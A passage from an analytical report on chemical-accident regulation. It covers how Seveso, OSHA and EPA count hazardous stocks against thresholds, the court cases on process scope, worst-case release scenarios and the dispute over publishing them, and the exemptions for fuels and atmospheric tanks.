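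Adding fractions makes sense only if a full threshold of one substance is about as dangerous as a full threshold of another. The Council did not set every quantity that way. Methanol's lower-tier quantity is 500 tonnes, ten times that of its category. In the sum for health hazards, 250 tonnes of methanol therefore counts as 0.5, the same as 5 tonnes of chlorine. If the category's 50 tonnes applied, it would count as 5.

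The expert group also considered a site that holds one flammable solvent, o-xylene, under three conditions: 5,000 tonnes at ordinary temperature, 10 tonnes under raised pressure and temperature, and 5 tonnes above its boiling point. The operator should treat these as three different substances. The 5,000 tonnes alone puts the site in the lower tier. For the upper tier, the sum is 5,000/50,000 + 10/200 + 5/50, or 0.25, which is below the threshold of 1. If the strictest quantity, 50 tonnes, applied to the whole stock, the site would hold about 100 times the upper-tier limit.

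### Small, temporary and transit stocks

An operator may ignore a stock of no more than 2% of the qualifying quantity if it is located where it could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site. The lower-tier quantity for chlorine is 10 tonnes, so the limit for such a stock is 200 kg. If a works has 9.9 tonnes of chlorine in its main tank and 150 kg in an isolated laboratory, the total is 10.05 tonnes, but the operator may leave out the laboratory's cylinders and stay below 10 tonnes.

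The directive applies the rule to substances present "only" in such small quantities, which could mean that the rule is unavailable if the site holds more of the same substance elsewhere. The expert group rejected that reading and applied the 2% test to each location. Taken literally, the group's approach would let a works keep 12 tonnes of chlorine in sixty isolated stores of 200 kg each without falling under the directive. But the works with 600 kg in each of 17 buildings has to count all of it.

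The 2% rule affects only whether the directive applies. An upper-tier site's safety report must still mention the small stocks and explain why they pose no major-accident hazard.

When asked about sites that exceed a threshold for less than six months, the expert group answered that the directive has no similar exemption for short periods. A site that temporarily drops below the threshold may prefer to keep complying so that it does not have to resubmit its notification and safety report when stocks rise again.

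Goods in transit can also count. The directive excludes temporary storage during transport, and one warehouse operator with 20 tonnes of substances in the most toxic category claimed that 16 tonnes of it was only passing through. The expert group answered that all 20 tonnes counted, because a warehouse's purpose is to store such goods and that amount is present continuously. The category's thresholds are 5 tonnes for the lower tier and 20 for the upper, so the warehouse is in the upper tier, though it would have been outside the directive if only 4 tonnes had counted. At airports, the fuel in storage and in the distribution pipes counts, but not the fuel in the tanks of parked aircraft.

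Countries can differ in how they apply the duty to count the largest quantity "likely to be present". According to the expert group, the maximum may be the amount the operator expects to hold, the capacity of the tanks or the amount in the permit, depending on the kind of site and national practice. A half-empty tank farm could therefore be above the threshold in one country and below it in another.

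### One substance in one process

OSHA's 1990 proposal applied to "processes" that involved a threshold quantity, and several commenters asked whether this meant adding up a chemical across the whole plant. OSHA replied that it did not, because a single accident is unlikely to release all of a chemical that is used in small amounts in scattered places, even if the plant's total exceeds the threshold. OSHA asked for comments on how close two places of use should be before their stocks count together.

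A few commenters wanted every stock in the plant counted, but most agreed with OSHA, which changed "processes" to "a process" in the final standard. Under the 1992 notice, the threshold quantity must also be present at one point in time. The standard therefore does not cover a plant that uses 50,000 lb of chlorine a year but never has more than 1,000 lb in a process. The supporters quoted in a later notice (OSHA, 2007) include Shell, BP and Amoco, which stood to have fewer processes covered. Their agreement shows that industry accepted the rule, but it is not evidence about how accidents spread.

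OSHA also does not add different toxic chemicals together. If a process has 1,400 lb of chlorine in one vessel and 1,400 lb of bromine in another, it has 93% of the threshold for each. The PSM standard does not apply, even though the fractions add up to 1.87. The Seveso rules would not apply either, because their thresholds are so much higher that the fractions would add up to less than 0.1.

EPA also counts each substance separately. The lack of a summation rule matters most at sites that use many poisons in modest amounts, such as specialty chemical plants. If a fire there broke open several vessels, workers could face a mixture of gases, each from a stock below its threshold.

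### Connected and nearby vessels

OSHA counts vessels as one process if they are "interconnected" or close enough for one release to involve both, which engineers call co-location. OSHA set no distance for co-location. In the 1992 notice, it described the test as a reasonable probability that an event such as an explosion would affect the vessels together, and it left employers to judge more distant vessels. Two tanks can count as separate if a dike fully contains a spill from a liquid tank and neither tank reaches the threshold alone.

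According to OSHA's 2007 notice, the agency must show that a release from one unconnected vessel could contribute to a release from the other. It need not show this for connected vessels, because the standard presumes that everything in a connected process can take part in a catastrophic release.

The presumption is simple to enforce, but it goes further than one of the documents OSHA cites in support. The American Petroleum Institute's guideline grouped equipment only if physical connections or proximity meant that it "could reasonably be expected to participate in a catastrophic release," whereas OSHA requires evidence of participation only when equipment is grouped by proximity.

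The co-location test is also unclear, because OSHA's 1992 and 2007 descriptions of it can give different results. A fire or a falling beam could break two chlorine cylinders standing side by side, so the 1992 description covers them. But chlorine leaking from one would not normally open the other, so they might not meet the 2007 description.

### The propane terminal at Delaware City

The 2007 notice arose from a dispute between OSHA and Motiva Enterprises, which ran a refinery at Delaware City with seven propane tanks, each able to store up to 100,000 lb. Pipes carried the propane over a wire fence to a terminal next door, run by another division of the company, where customers filled their tanker trucks. The pipes to the terminal could hold less than 10,000 lb in total, but about 39,000 lb could flow into a truck in 30 minutes. In November 2002 OSHA cited Motiva under the PSM standard and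 proposed a penalty of $2,500. Motiva accepted that the standard applied to the refinery but denied that it applied to the terminal.

An administrative law judge sided with OSHA, reasoning that storing, moving and loading the propane was one activity. Motiva took the case to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), the independent body that decides challenges to OSHA's citations. In *Secretary of Labor v. Motiva Enterprises, LLC* (September 2006), the commissioners agreed that the activity involved more than 10,000 lb because each tank normally held that much, but they threw out the citations.

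The commissioners relied on a phrase that applies only to flammables. The standard covers 10,000 lb of flammable liquid or gas "on site in one location", and OSHA had argued that the pipes alone satisfied this. The commissioners replied that this reading gave the phrase no meaning of its own. The facts agreed by the two sides also did not include the distance between the tanks and the terminal, or whether an accident at one could affect the other. The commissioners did not rule that the terminal was outside the standard. They left OSHA to explain the phrase and declined to decide whether the refinery and the terminal were separate operations.

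Nine months later, OSHA answered that the phrase mainly repeats the definition of a process and adds a boundary. The vessels must stand on adjoining or nearby land controlled by one employer or a group of affiliated employers. Propane in a truck or pipeline beyond that land does not count toward the threshold. OSHA conceded that the terms overlap but argued that the history of the rule supported its reading. Under the 2007 interpretation, a terminal like Motiva's would probably fall under the standard even without the missing evidence about distance, because the same company controlled both sides of the fence and pipes joined them.

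### The boiler at Wynnewood

The most important court ruling on interconnection concerns equipment that added nothing to the quantity of dangerous substances. A steam boiler exploded at a refinery in Wynnewood, Oklahoma, in 2012 and killed two workers, according to the Network for Public Health Law's case summary, *Scalia v. Wynnewood Refining Co., LLC*. OSHA cited the refinery for violating the PSM standard, and the company argued that the standard did not apply to the boiler.

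In *Wynnewood Refining* (2019), OSHRC upheld violations for which a judge had set a total penalty of $58,000. Eleven of the twelve violations involved a boiler. According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Tenth Circuit Upholds OSHA Interpretations on Scope of PSM Standard*, the boiler sent steam to the refinery's catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, and the unit sent refinery gas back to the boiler. The cracking unit was a covered process, so OSHRC treated the connected boiler as part of it.

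The company appealed to the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. Five trade associations filed briefs as outside parties, including groups for oil refiners, chemical makers, corn refiners and oilseed processors. The court upheld the commission's decision in *Scalia v. Wynnewood Refining Co., LLC* (2020). According to the Louisiana Law Blog, the court ruled that a boiler can be part of a process even if it contains no highly hazardous chemical, and that OSHA does not have to show that it could release one. The court also held that the company had waived its argument that the boiler was not interconnected with a covered process.

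The court accepted that connection is enough, but because of the waiver it did not have to decide how indirect a connection can be. Steam, cooling water and fuel gas lines run through almost every part of a refinery, so on a literal reading most of the plant could be one process. In the Wynnewood case, that reading affected only which equipment the safety duties covered, because the cracking unit was already in the program. For a plant with several small stocks, it could also determine whether the program applies at all, if a shared utility line is enough to add the stocks together.

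Spencer Fane's *Federal Court Affirms OSHA's Broad Interpretation of its Process Safety Management Standard* warns plant owners that the ruling could also widen their duties under EPA's risk management rule. This is plausible because EPA's definition of a process is identical to OSHA's, but the court interpreted only OSHA's standard.

### Mixtures

Dilution also complicates the count. OSHA (1992) wrote in a letter to a Missouri official that the thresholds for toxic and reactive chemicals applied only to pure or "chemical grade" substances unless the list gave a concentration, as it does for hydrogen peroxide (52% or more). OSHA later changed its position. Oregon OSHA's *National Emphasis Program (NEP)* (1993), a state directive revised in 2018, includes a federal memorandum of July 2016 on the concentrations that count. Where the list gives no concentration, employers now count the weight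 of a chemical in any mixture that contains at least 1% of it, but they may leave it out if its partial pressure (the share of the vapor pressure due to that chemical) is below 10 mm Hg. EPA's rule has the same two cut-offs for toxic substances.

A tank holding 20,000 lb of solvent with 10% dissolved chlorine contains 2,000 lb of chlorine. Under the 1992 letter, none of that chlorine counted. It now exceeds OSHA's threshold of 1,500 lb but not EPA's threshold of 2,500 lb.

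Seveso operators instead count the whole weight of a mixture, including the water or solvent, if it is concentrated enough to keep the hazard classification of the pure substance. A weaker mixture does not count as that substance. The expert group makes an exception for fireworks and other explosive articles, for which the operator counts only the explosive content if it is known. Counting the whole weight is simpler because the operator needs only the classification and the total. But it overstates the amount of poison in a weak mixture, and a small change in concentration can remove a large stock from the count.

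### When splitting a stock lowers the hazard

In its 1992 notice, OSHA suggested that small firms could disperse their stock around the site so that a release in one place would not cause a release in another. This was an alternative to ordering smaller, more frequent deliveries, which reduces the total stock. Dispersal leaves the total unchanged, so it can improve safety only by making accidents smaller.

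In OSHA's plume model, 1,350 lb of chlorine produces 20 ppm at 100 meters. Half that amount produces the same concentration at about 70 meters and covers roughly half the area. If two half-size stores are each as likely to leak as the original one, leaks would be twice as frequent but each would cover about half the area, so the expected area affected stays about the same. For explosives, the damage distance shrinks only with the cube root of the weight, so two half-size explosions would together damage about a quarter more ground than one full-size explosion.

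Splitting therefore mainly reduces the size of the worst accident. This is a benefit under a standard meant to prevent catastrophes, but only if the stores fail independently. An earthquake, a flood or a spreading fire can damage several at once. Extra stores may also mean more connections to make and more places where workers handle the chemical.

The gain is smaller still if the operator takes less care once the inventory falls below the threshold. A plant that divides 2,000 lb of chlorine into two remote stores of 1,000 lb falls below OSHA's threshold and no longer has to carry out the standard's hazard analysis, maintenance program and audits. If leaks then become more frequent, the split could increase the expected harm even though each leak is smaller.

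Removing the pipe between two adjacent 6,000 lb propane tanks ends their interconnection, but one fire could still destroy both. The co-location test should still require their quantities to be added together, although OSHA then has to prove that one tank could affect the other. Transferring one tank to a subsidiary would not keep the quantities separate, because OSHA's 2007 interpretation counts affiliated employers together.

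Seveso counts the stock across an operator's whole establishment, so moving large tanks apart on the same site does not reduce the total. Dividing the land between two independent companies could reduce it, because each would count only its own stock. Two neighbors with 6 tonnes of chlorine each would both be below the lower-tier quantity, even if only a fence separated their tanks.

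## Worst-case release scenarios and the dispute over publishing them, 1996–1999

A threshold quantity does not depend on who lives near a site, so EPA's rule covers two waterworks with equal stocks of chlorine in the same way, even if one is surrounded by fields and the other by apartment blocks. Section 112(r) also requires covered sites to assess possible accidental releases. EPA's 1996 rule made this assessment a standard calculation of how far harm could spread and how many people live within that distance.

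The worst-case result helps decide whether a process qualifies for Program 1, but EPA wanted it mainly for the public. The agency thought that regulations alone would not guarantee safety, and that residents and officials who knew the local hazards would work with companies to reduce them.

### The prescribed accident

The worst-case release scenario is the failure of a single vessel or pipe that carries harm the farthest. The operator measures the distance to an "endpoint", a set level of poison or blast, using these assumptions:

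- A toxic gas all escapes within 10 minutes, at ground level.
- A toxic liquid spills at once and spreads into a pool 1 centimeter deep, then evaporates.
- A flammable substance all turns to vapor and explodes.
- The wind blows at 1.5 meters per second and the air is very stable (class F), unless local records show that conditions were never that calm in the past three years.
- Passive safeguards, such as dikes and walls, work if they would survive the accident. Safeguards that need people, machinery or power, such as shutoff valves and water sprays, fail.

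EPA defended the last assumption with accident records, in which explosions had destroyed the pipes that supplied water for firefighting.

The operator must use the vessel whose release would reach farthest beyond the fence, which is not always the largest. A small reactor at high pressure near the fence may threaten more of the neighborhood than a large storage tank in the middle of the site. An operator with a written rule to keep a tank half full may base the calculation on half a tank, but violates EPA's rule if it then fills the tank past that level without redoing the analysis.

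### A propane explosion

For flammables, the endpoint is a blast overpressure of 1 pound per square inch, enough to break windows. EPA's formula converts the fuel into an equivalent weight of TNT:

D = 17 × (0.1 × W × H ÷ 4,680)^(1/3)

D is the distance in meters, W is the weight of fuel in kilograms and H is the heat the fuel gives off when it burns, which for propane is 46,333 kilojoules per kilogram. The figure 4,680 is the energy of TNT in the same units. The factor 0.1 is EPA's cautious assumption that a tenth of the fuel's energy goes into the blast.

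For 10,000 lb of propane, the threshold quantity, the calculation is:

1. The weight is 4,536 kg.
2. Multiplying by 46,333 and dividing by 4,680 gives the energy of about 44,900 kg of TNT, and a tenth of that is 4,490 kg.
3. The cube root of 4,490 is 16.5, and 17 times 16.5 is about 280 meters.

Because distance scales with the cube root of quantity, ten times as much propane reaches only about twice as far. A 100,000 lb tank, the size of those at Motiva's refinery, gives a distance of about 600 meters. If all seven of Motiva's tanks exploded as one cloud, the distance would be about 1,150 meters, but the rule's worst-case scenario covers only one vessel. Dividing a 100,000 lb stock among ten connected tanks would cut the worst-case distance from 600 to 280 meters, but the site would still be covered by the rule because the threshold applies to the total quantity in the process.

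EPA had considered counting material that could drain from connected equipment as part of the failed vessel's release. Many commenters objected, and EPA dropped the idea because the drainage was hard to calculate and would probably make the release last longer without making it faster. This argument applies better to a leaking toxic liquid than to a fire that spreads from one propane tank to the next.

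### A chlorine release

Poisonous gases usually travel much farther. Their endpoint is the ERPG-2 value (3 ppm for chlorine), the concentration that nearly everyone could breathe for an hour without irreversible harm or symptoms that would keep them from escaping. EPA rejected the higher ERPG-3 values because it considered them lethal and said they would not protect the public. Only about 30 of the listed poisons had ERPG values, so for most of the others EPA used the levels of concern from its emergency planning work.

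The plume model that OSHA used for its thresholds gives a rough estimate of the distance. If 2,500 lb of chlorine, EPA's threshold quantity, escapes in 10 minutes, the release rate is about 1.9 kg per second. In a built-up area with EPA's worst-case weather, the concentration would stay above 3 ppm for about 5 km (3 miles) downwind. The 1 psi circle around the propane tank has a radius of 280 meters, so the chlorine circle covers more than 300 times the area.

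The plume model treats a 10-minute release as if it were continuous, so 5 km is probably an overestimate. EPA's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2009) has a separate table for chlorine, based on more realistic assumptions, and describes that table's results as less conservative than those of the general tables. For all toxic substances, the guidance gives distances from 0.1 to 25 miles.

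A circle with a 5 km radius covers about 80 square kilometers. At 20 people per square kilometer, about 1,600 people live inside it, and at a city density of 2,000, about 160,000 do. Doubling the radius quadruples the area, so an error in the distance causes a proportionally larger error in the population. EPA warns that its results are very coarse beyond about 6 to 10 miles, where almost no measurements exist to check them.

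### The alternative scenario

Sites in Programs 2 and 3 must also describe less extreme accidents, one for each toxic substance and one for all flammables together. EPA first called these "more likely" scenarios but renamed them "alternative" scenarios because serious accidents of any kind are rare and it did not want to suggest that people should expect one.

The operator chooses which accident to model and may draw on the site's own history, but must pick one that would reach an endpoint off site if any could. The operator may assume that valves and sprays work as designed, and uses weather typical for the site. For flammables, the operator may calculate the reach of a fire instead of a blast, using radiant heat strong enough to blister skin in 40 seconds.

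Weather alone makes a large difference. If the same 2,500 lb of chlorine escaped in 10 minutes on an ordinary day, with a wind of 3 meters per second and neutral atmospheric stability, the plume model would give a distance of about 1.2 km instead of 5 km. Most alternative scenarios would also involve a smaller leak, so the two distances a site files can differ by much more.

### Whether worst cases are credible

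EPA's original 1993 proposal defined the worst case as the instantaneous loss of everything in a process. Hundreds of commenters replied that this could not physically happen in a complex plant, and that information about a "non-credible" accident would not be useful to neighbors or emergency services. EPA largely agreed. It limited the scenario to one vessel and took the 10-minute release from its existing guidance for local emergency planners.

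Other commenters still found the worst-case weather assumptions too pessimistic, while some thought that even dikes should be assumed to fail. EPA kept the weather assumptions and allowed facilities to assume that dikes would hold. It later conceded in its guidance that the prescribed combination of conditions "occurs rarely and is unlikely to persist for very long".

EPA mainly replied that the scenario is meant to start a discussion between a site and its neighbors, and that emergency planners should not rely on it alone. The National Safety Council's *Evaluating Chemical Hazards in the Community* (1999), a guide written under an agreement with EPA, warns that judging danger only by worst cases can mislead people and alarm them needlessly. Like a threshold quantity, the worst case measures hazard and not risk, so a safe plant and an unsafe one with the same stock have similar worst-case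 results.

The scenarios are more useful for comparing sites, since every operator starts from the same assumptions. However, operators may use any recognized model, although some commenters wanted EPA to prescribe one so that the results would be comparable. EPA acknowledges in its guidance that results sometimes "vary considerably from model to model", so an operator can shorten its worst-case distance just by changing the software.

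### What sites filed

The first plans were due on 21 June 1999. Kleindorfer, Belke and colleagues (2003), in *Accident Epidemiology and the U.S. Chemical Industry*, analyzed filings that EPA collected from more than 15,000 facilities between 1999 and 2001. They describe the scenario data as a key input for site security decisions by government planners, facility managers and insurers, but EPA had intended the data to help communities prevent accidents.

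The population figure in each plan is the number of residents within a circle around the site. The Congressional Research Service memo *RMP Facilities in the United States as of May 2005*, which sorted the sites by this figure, describes the same method. Operators can take the number from the census and round it to two significant digits. They must note schools, hospitals, prisons and large workplaces inside the circle but need not count the people in them, so the figure can be too low for a business district on a weekday.

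The figure is usually much too high for a single accident. Operators draw a full circle because nobody can predict the wind direction, but a drifting cloud reaches only part of the circle. A blast spreads in all directions, so the count for a flammable substance is closer to the number of people one accident could affect.

In comments on EPA's 2026 proposal, Earthjustice, an environmental law organization, estimated that more than 177 million Americans, about half the population, live in at least one worst-case zone. The figure is a measure of how widespread the hazard is, not an estimate of casualties, because no accident could affect more than a tiny part of that total and most zones will never have a worst-case release.

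### The plan to put the scenarios online

In 1996 EPA intended to let anyone read and search the risk management plans electronically. A town could download the filings of all similar plants and check whether its own plant kept an unusually large stock. EPA also expected companies to learn from each other's safety practices.

Critics objected that terrorists could search the same database. By May 1999, a month before the first plans were due, EPA had agreed not to put the scenarios on the internet but still planned to give out paper copies on request. According to the National Safety Council's guide, it had not decided how to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records. Anyone who obtained the records could have scanned them and published them online.

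Congress closed the gap that summer with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which also exempted many fuels from the program. The act required the government to write new rules on access to the scenarios, based on assessments of whether online publication increased the risk of terrorism and other crime and whether it reduced the risk of accidents.

The Department of Justice (2000), which wrote the assessment of crime, called the risk that terrorists would try to cause an industrial chemical release "real and credible", citing trends in terrorism and criminals' interest in weapons of mass destruction. It argued that the scenarios would offer "one-stop shopping" for the best targets among 15,000 sites, and that the internet was the most dangerous way to publish them because readers could remain anonymous. EPA wrote the assessment of accident prevention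 and pointed out that Congress had required the plans to be available to the public.

The Justice Department's argument against publication is strongest for the full national collection of scenarios. Anyone who knows which chemical a site holds, and roughly how much, can estimate the worst case from EPA's published tables, so withholding one site's scenario protects little. A ranked list of every site in the country would save an attacker a great deal of work, and residents do not need it because they usually want to know about only one or two nearby plants.

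### Reading rooms

The access rules of August 2000 follow this distinction. Visitors to federal reading rooms must show identification. They may read and take notes on the scenarios of up to ten sites a month, plus any that could affect the district where they live or work, but they may not photocopy them.

These limits suit a resident with time to travel, but they seriously hinder the comparisons that EPA had in mind in 1996, because reading the scenarios of 300 similar plants at ten a month would take two and a half years. The judgment about terrorism behind the limits is also hard to test, since nobody can count the attacks they prevented.

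EPA also offers an online service, the Vulnerable Zone Indicator System, where users can enter an address to find out whether an accident at a site in the program could affect it. The service does this without publishing a list of potential targets.

### The public data tool, 2024–2026

The restrictions of 1999 and 2000 apply to the scenarios, and the rest of each plan remained open to the public. On 1 March 2024 EPA put some of that information online in a searchable tool, including the names of the dangerous substances at each site. Ten days later it published a rule intended partly to improve public access to information on chemical hazards. The tool was still running in January 2025, according to EPA's *Accessing RMP Data*.

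By late April 2025, EPA had removed public access to chemical plant hazard data, and Coming Clean (2025), a coalition of environmental health groups, complained about this in a letter to the agency. The American Chemistry Council and other industry groups had asked for the removal, citing security, according to reporting by The Lever summarized in Environmental Health News' *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure*.

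EPA's February 2026 proposal would change the 2024 provisions on access to information. In its comments, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, called the aim of transparency laudable "to some extent" but argued that published data could help terrorists and hostile states choose targets. EDGI (2026), a group that tracks the government's environmental data, replied that EPA had not justified the proposed limits and that they would put emergency crews, workers and neighbors at unnecessary risk. It added that removing the data had made it harder for the public to comment on the proposal.

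The security argument is weaker here than for the scenarios, because a chemical's name does not show how many people a release could reach. But a searchable national list saves an attacker some work, which was the Justice Department's main concern. EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information*, updated on 22 July 2026, still listed the tool as offline while the agency reviewed the comments. The reading rooms remained open, and people could request some of the other information under the Freedom of Information Act.

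## Exemptions for fuels, retailers and atmospheric tanks in US rules, 1992–2016

The 1999 act that restricted access to worst-case scenarios also exempted most propane users and retail dealers from EPA's program, however large their tanks. OSHA had made similar exemptions in 1992 for fuels that a workplace burns itself, flammable liquids in unpressurized tanks, and retail businesses. Exempt stock does not count toward the threshold quantity, whatever its size. The table shows how federal rules now treat some common stocks above the threshold.

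| Stock | OSHA (PSM) | EPA (RMP) |
|---|---|---|
| Propane that heats a factory | Exempt, unless it is part of a process with another covered chemical | Exempt |
| Hydrogen burned as a fuel | Covered, because only hydrocarbon fuels are exempt | Exempt |
| Propane at a wholesaler, or used as a raw material | Covered | Covered |
| Gasoline in an unpressurized depot tank | Exempt | Exempt |
| Pentane in an unpressurized, uncooled tank, used as a raw material | Exempt | Covered |
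| Ammonia at a farm-supply dealer | OSHA does not enforce the standard | Covered |

### Propane and other fuels

When EPA issued its list of substances in January 1994, it proposed not to count flammable substances that a site burned as its own fuel, and asked for evidence about their hazards. It dropped the idea in June 1996 because neither the agency nor the commenters had found any evidence that a substance was less flammable or volatile when used as fuel. EPA later explained that simple equipment and industry safety codes could make accidents less likely, but it thought operators could allow for this in their own safety programs, so the threshold continued to depend only on hazard.

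The National Propane Gas Association challenged the RMP rule in the federal appeals court in Washington. On 27 April 1999, eight weeks before the first risk management plans were due, the court suspended the rule for propane.

A month later EPA proposed its own exemption, for processes with no more than 67,000 lb of a hydrocarbon fuel. The agency had not realized how many small businesses kept more than 10,000 lb of propane, often in rural areas without piped gas. It had expected the rule to cover at most about 300 farms, but now estimated about 5,300. Restaurants and hotels also exceeded the threshold.

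EPA gave several reasons why fuel was less risky than the same substance in a chemical plant. A heating system usually consists of a tank, pipes and a burner, and suppliers refill the tank once a month or less. All 50 states had adopted the National Fire Protection Association's propane code or something close to it. A burning cloud needs turbulence to produce a blast, and the pipes and structures of a refinery create far more turbulence than an open farmyard does. Suppliers add a strong smell to propane so people notice leaks. EPA thought these points together justified an exemption, though no single one was enough.

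Nearly all of these reasons concern how people store and use propane. EPA had heard similar points before 1996 and had judged them irrelevant to the threshold, but by 1999 it had changed its estimate of how many small sites the threshold would cover.

To set the 67,000 lb limit, EPA first modeled how much fuel would have to explode to cause potentially lethal indirect effects, such as collapsing buildings, 100 meters away. It then chose the common tank size that best matched the range of results. An 18,000-gallon tank filled to 88% holds about 67,000 lb of propane.

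The amount of fuel needed for a given blast depends heavily on the share of the fuel's energy that goes into the blast. EPA's worst-case formula puts this share at 10%, but the model for the exemption used 1% to 3%, which alone raises the amount needed by a factor of 3 to 10. Under the worst-case formula, 67,000 lb of propane would break windows about 530 meters away. EPA defended the lower percentages as typical of fuel use. It said it had needed cautious assumptions for the original threshold because that threshold also had to work for refineries.

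### The 1999 fuel exemption

Congress was already working on a wider exemption. In May 1999 the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works voted 12 to 6 to approve a bill that would remove fuels from the program. Its report on the bill, *Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), contains the arguments of both sides.

The majority argued that Congress had written section 112(r) after Bhopal to deal with poisonous releases, and that EPA had gone too far by listing substances that do harm only by fire or explosion. This is hard to reconcile with the section, which requires EPA to consider combustibility and flammability when it sets thresholds. The majority also pointed out that EPA had left out gasoline, although accidental gasoline releases outnumbered propane releases by ten to one. But that ratio is for releases, not explosions, and spilled gasoline evaporates much more slowly than escaping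 propane.

The majority's third argument was that the fire protection association could revise its propane code to give firefighters the information they needed, at a lower cost than a federal program. Four senators who opposed the bill agreed that this might work, but objected that the bill did nothing to bring it about. Firefighters had told the committee that EPA's program would require propane distributors to give them critical information that no other program required.

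The opponents also cited the 1984 explosions at a propane storage terminal in Mexico City, which killed 650 people, and the 1989 explosion at the chemical complex near Houston. Neither site was a farm or hotel burning its own fuel, but the Mexico City example was relevant because the committee's bill would have exempted any fuel held for sale, including the stock of a large terminal. Before passing the law, Congress limited the exemption for fuel held for sale to retail facilities, so a terminal that sells mainly to dealers remains in the program.

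President Clinton signed the act on 5 August 1999. The trade magazine EHS Today reported in *RMP Law Reduces Most Propane Rules* (1999) that the propane industry was "elated" while environmental groups appeared indifferent.

The *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) defines a retail facility as one that earns more than half of its income from direct sales to end users, or sells more than half of its fuel by volume through a cylinder exchange program, in which customers swap empty cylinders for full ones. The act sets no upper limit on quantity. It allows EPA to list a fuel only if a fire or explosion would cause acute health effects other than those of heat and blast, such as poisoning by the smoke. EPA concluded that none of its listed flammable substances met this test.

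The court lifted its suspension in January 2000, after EPA and NPGA asked it to end the case. In March, EPA (2000) implemented the act by rule and withdrew the 67,000 lb proposal. It could not just delete propane from the list, because some plants use propane as a raw material and any flammable substance could serve as a fuel. The exemption therefore depends on how the operator uses the substance. If two neighbors each have a 100,000 lb propane tank, and one burns the propane to heat greenhouses while the other makes chemicals from it, only the second is in the program.

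The industry has since used the act as a precedent. In its *DHS CFATS Reauthorization Issue Brief* (2023), NPGA discussed a Department of Homeland Security program that protected chemical sites from attack and had a threshold of 60,000 lb for propane. NPGA called propane "a community commodity" more than a chemical, and pointed out that Congress had already exempted fuel users and retailers from EPA's rules.

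### How much of the shortfall fuel explains

EPA's 1996 forecast of about 66,000 facilities was more than four times the roughly 15,000 that filed plans. By 1999 the agency had raised its forecast to 69,485 sites, including 12,500 propane retailers, 16,100 other propane users and 5,300 farms. These figures can be used to estimate how much of the difference between the forecast and the filings was due to fuel.

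| | EPA's forecast | Under the 67,000 lb proposal | If the act freed every propane site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propane retailers | 12,500 | 11,250 | 0 |
| Propane users | 16,100 | 2,700 | 0 |
| Farms | 5,300 | 780 | 0 |
| All other sites | 35,585 | 35,585 | 35,585 |
| Total | 69,485 | about 50,300 | 35,585 |

The last column is an upper limit on the effect of the act, since some of these sites may not have qualified. It is consistent with the Congressional Budget Office's estimate that the Senate bill would exempt almost half of nearly 70,000 sites. Most of the difference between EPA's proposal and the act comes from retailers. EPA wanted to keep nearly all of them in the program because they handle and transfer fuel so often.

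On these figures, fuel accounts for at most 33,900 of the roughly 54,500 missing sites, or 62%. Using the 1996 forecast of 66,000 and EPA's original guess of 300 farms, the share is about 57%. Either way, more than 20,000 expected sites are missing for other reasons.

EPA may have overestimated the number of chemical users, or some sites may have cut their stocks or failed to file. An overestimate is easy to believe, since EPA's first estimate for farms was also far off, though it was too low, by a factor of almost 18.

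EPA found about 1,966 risk management plans that listed a substance likely to be a fuel, and wrote to each facility to explain how to withdraw or correct its plan. It could not remove the plans itself, because they did not show whether the facility burned the substance, sold it or used it as a raw material.

### Unpressurized tanks and the Meer decision

OSHA's 10,000 lb threshold for flammable liquids does not apply to liquids "stored in atmospheric tanks or transferred" if they stay below their boiling point without cooling. An atmospheric tank is designed for a pressure of no more than 0.5 pounds per square inch above that of the surrounding air.

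The physical argument for the exemption is that a liquid below its boiling point evaporates slowly when it spills. A separate OSHA standard on flammable liquids can also apply to the tanks.

The exemption does not mention tanks that feed a plant through a pipe. Because OSHA's definition of a process treats connected vessels as a single process, the agency held that a tank lost its exemption once it was connected to a process. It said so in a 1993 letter and in its guidance, but never in the standard.

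Meer Corporation used alcohol from atmospheric tanks to make plant extracts for food and drug companies in North Bergen, New Jersey. In January 1995 OSHA cited it for violations of the PSM standard. The company admitted that it stored more than 10,000 lb of flammable liquid but claimed the exemption for atmospheric tanks. In *Secretary of Labor v. Meer Corporation*, administrative law judge DeBenedetto rejected all of the PSM citations.

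One of the judge's reasons was a lack of evidence about how the tanks were connected to the plant. One inspector had described fixed pipes, but the other testified that workers attached a rubber hose to fill each vessel. There was no evidence that the hose stayed in place during processing. An OSHA official who had helped to write the standard agreed that a tank would not become part of a process if workers carried its contents there in drums. The judge saw no logical difference between using a drum and using a temporary hose.

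The other reason had much wider effects. The judge found that nothing in the exemption or the definition of a process warned employers that connecting a tank would end its exemption. OSHA had added that condition in its guidance and could not penalize a company for breaking a rule that the standard did not clearly state.

Miles (1997), in *Coverage of Stored Flammables Under the Process Safety Management Standard*, told OSHA's regional offices that the agency would not appeal the decision, because the problem lay in the standard's text. Until OSHA amended the standard, inspectors were to exclude the contents of exempt tanks from the threshold count, even if the tanks were connected to a process. In serious cases they could still use OSHA's general duty clause, but only after involving the agency's lawyers.

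Suppose a plant's mixing vessels hold 9,000 lb of solvent and are piped to an atmospheric tank holding 500,000 lb. Under its earlier reading, OSHA would have counted all 509,000 lb, about 50 times the 10,000 lb threshold. Since the Meer decision, OSHA has counted only the 9,000 lb in the vessels, so the PSM standard does not apply. It would apply if the plant added 1,000 lb to the vessels, although this would hardly change the amount that could burn.

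The decision also fits badly with the later Wynnewood ruling, under which pipes can make a steam boiler part of a covered process. Under the earlier decision, half a million pounds of solvent connected to a process by a pipe does not count toward the threshold.

### The exemption and storage-tank accidents

EPA refused in 1994 to exempt unpressurized tanks, but its rule still covers few of the tanks that OSHA exempts. EPA lists only the most volatile flammable liquids, which never included Meer's alcohol. In January 1998 it also stopped counting toward its thresholds the listed substances in gasoline used as fuel and in crude oil before processing. Most large tank farms are therefore outside both the OSHA and EPA programs.

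Accidents at fuel depots have shown that liquids in unpressurized tanks can produce large vapor clouds. At Buncefield, north of London, operators overfilled a gasoline tank in December 2005, and more than 250,000 liters spilled over the top. The gasoline broke into droplets as it fell, so it evaporated much faster than it would have from a pool on the ground. The cloud exploded and injured 43 people, but nobody died, partly because the explosion happened early on a Sunday morning.

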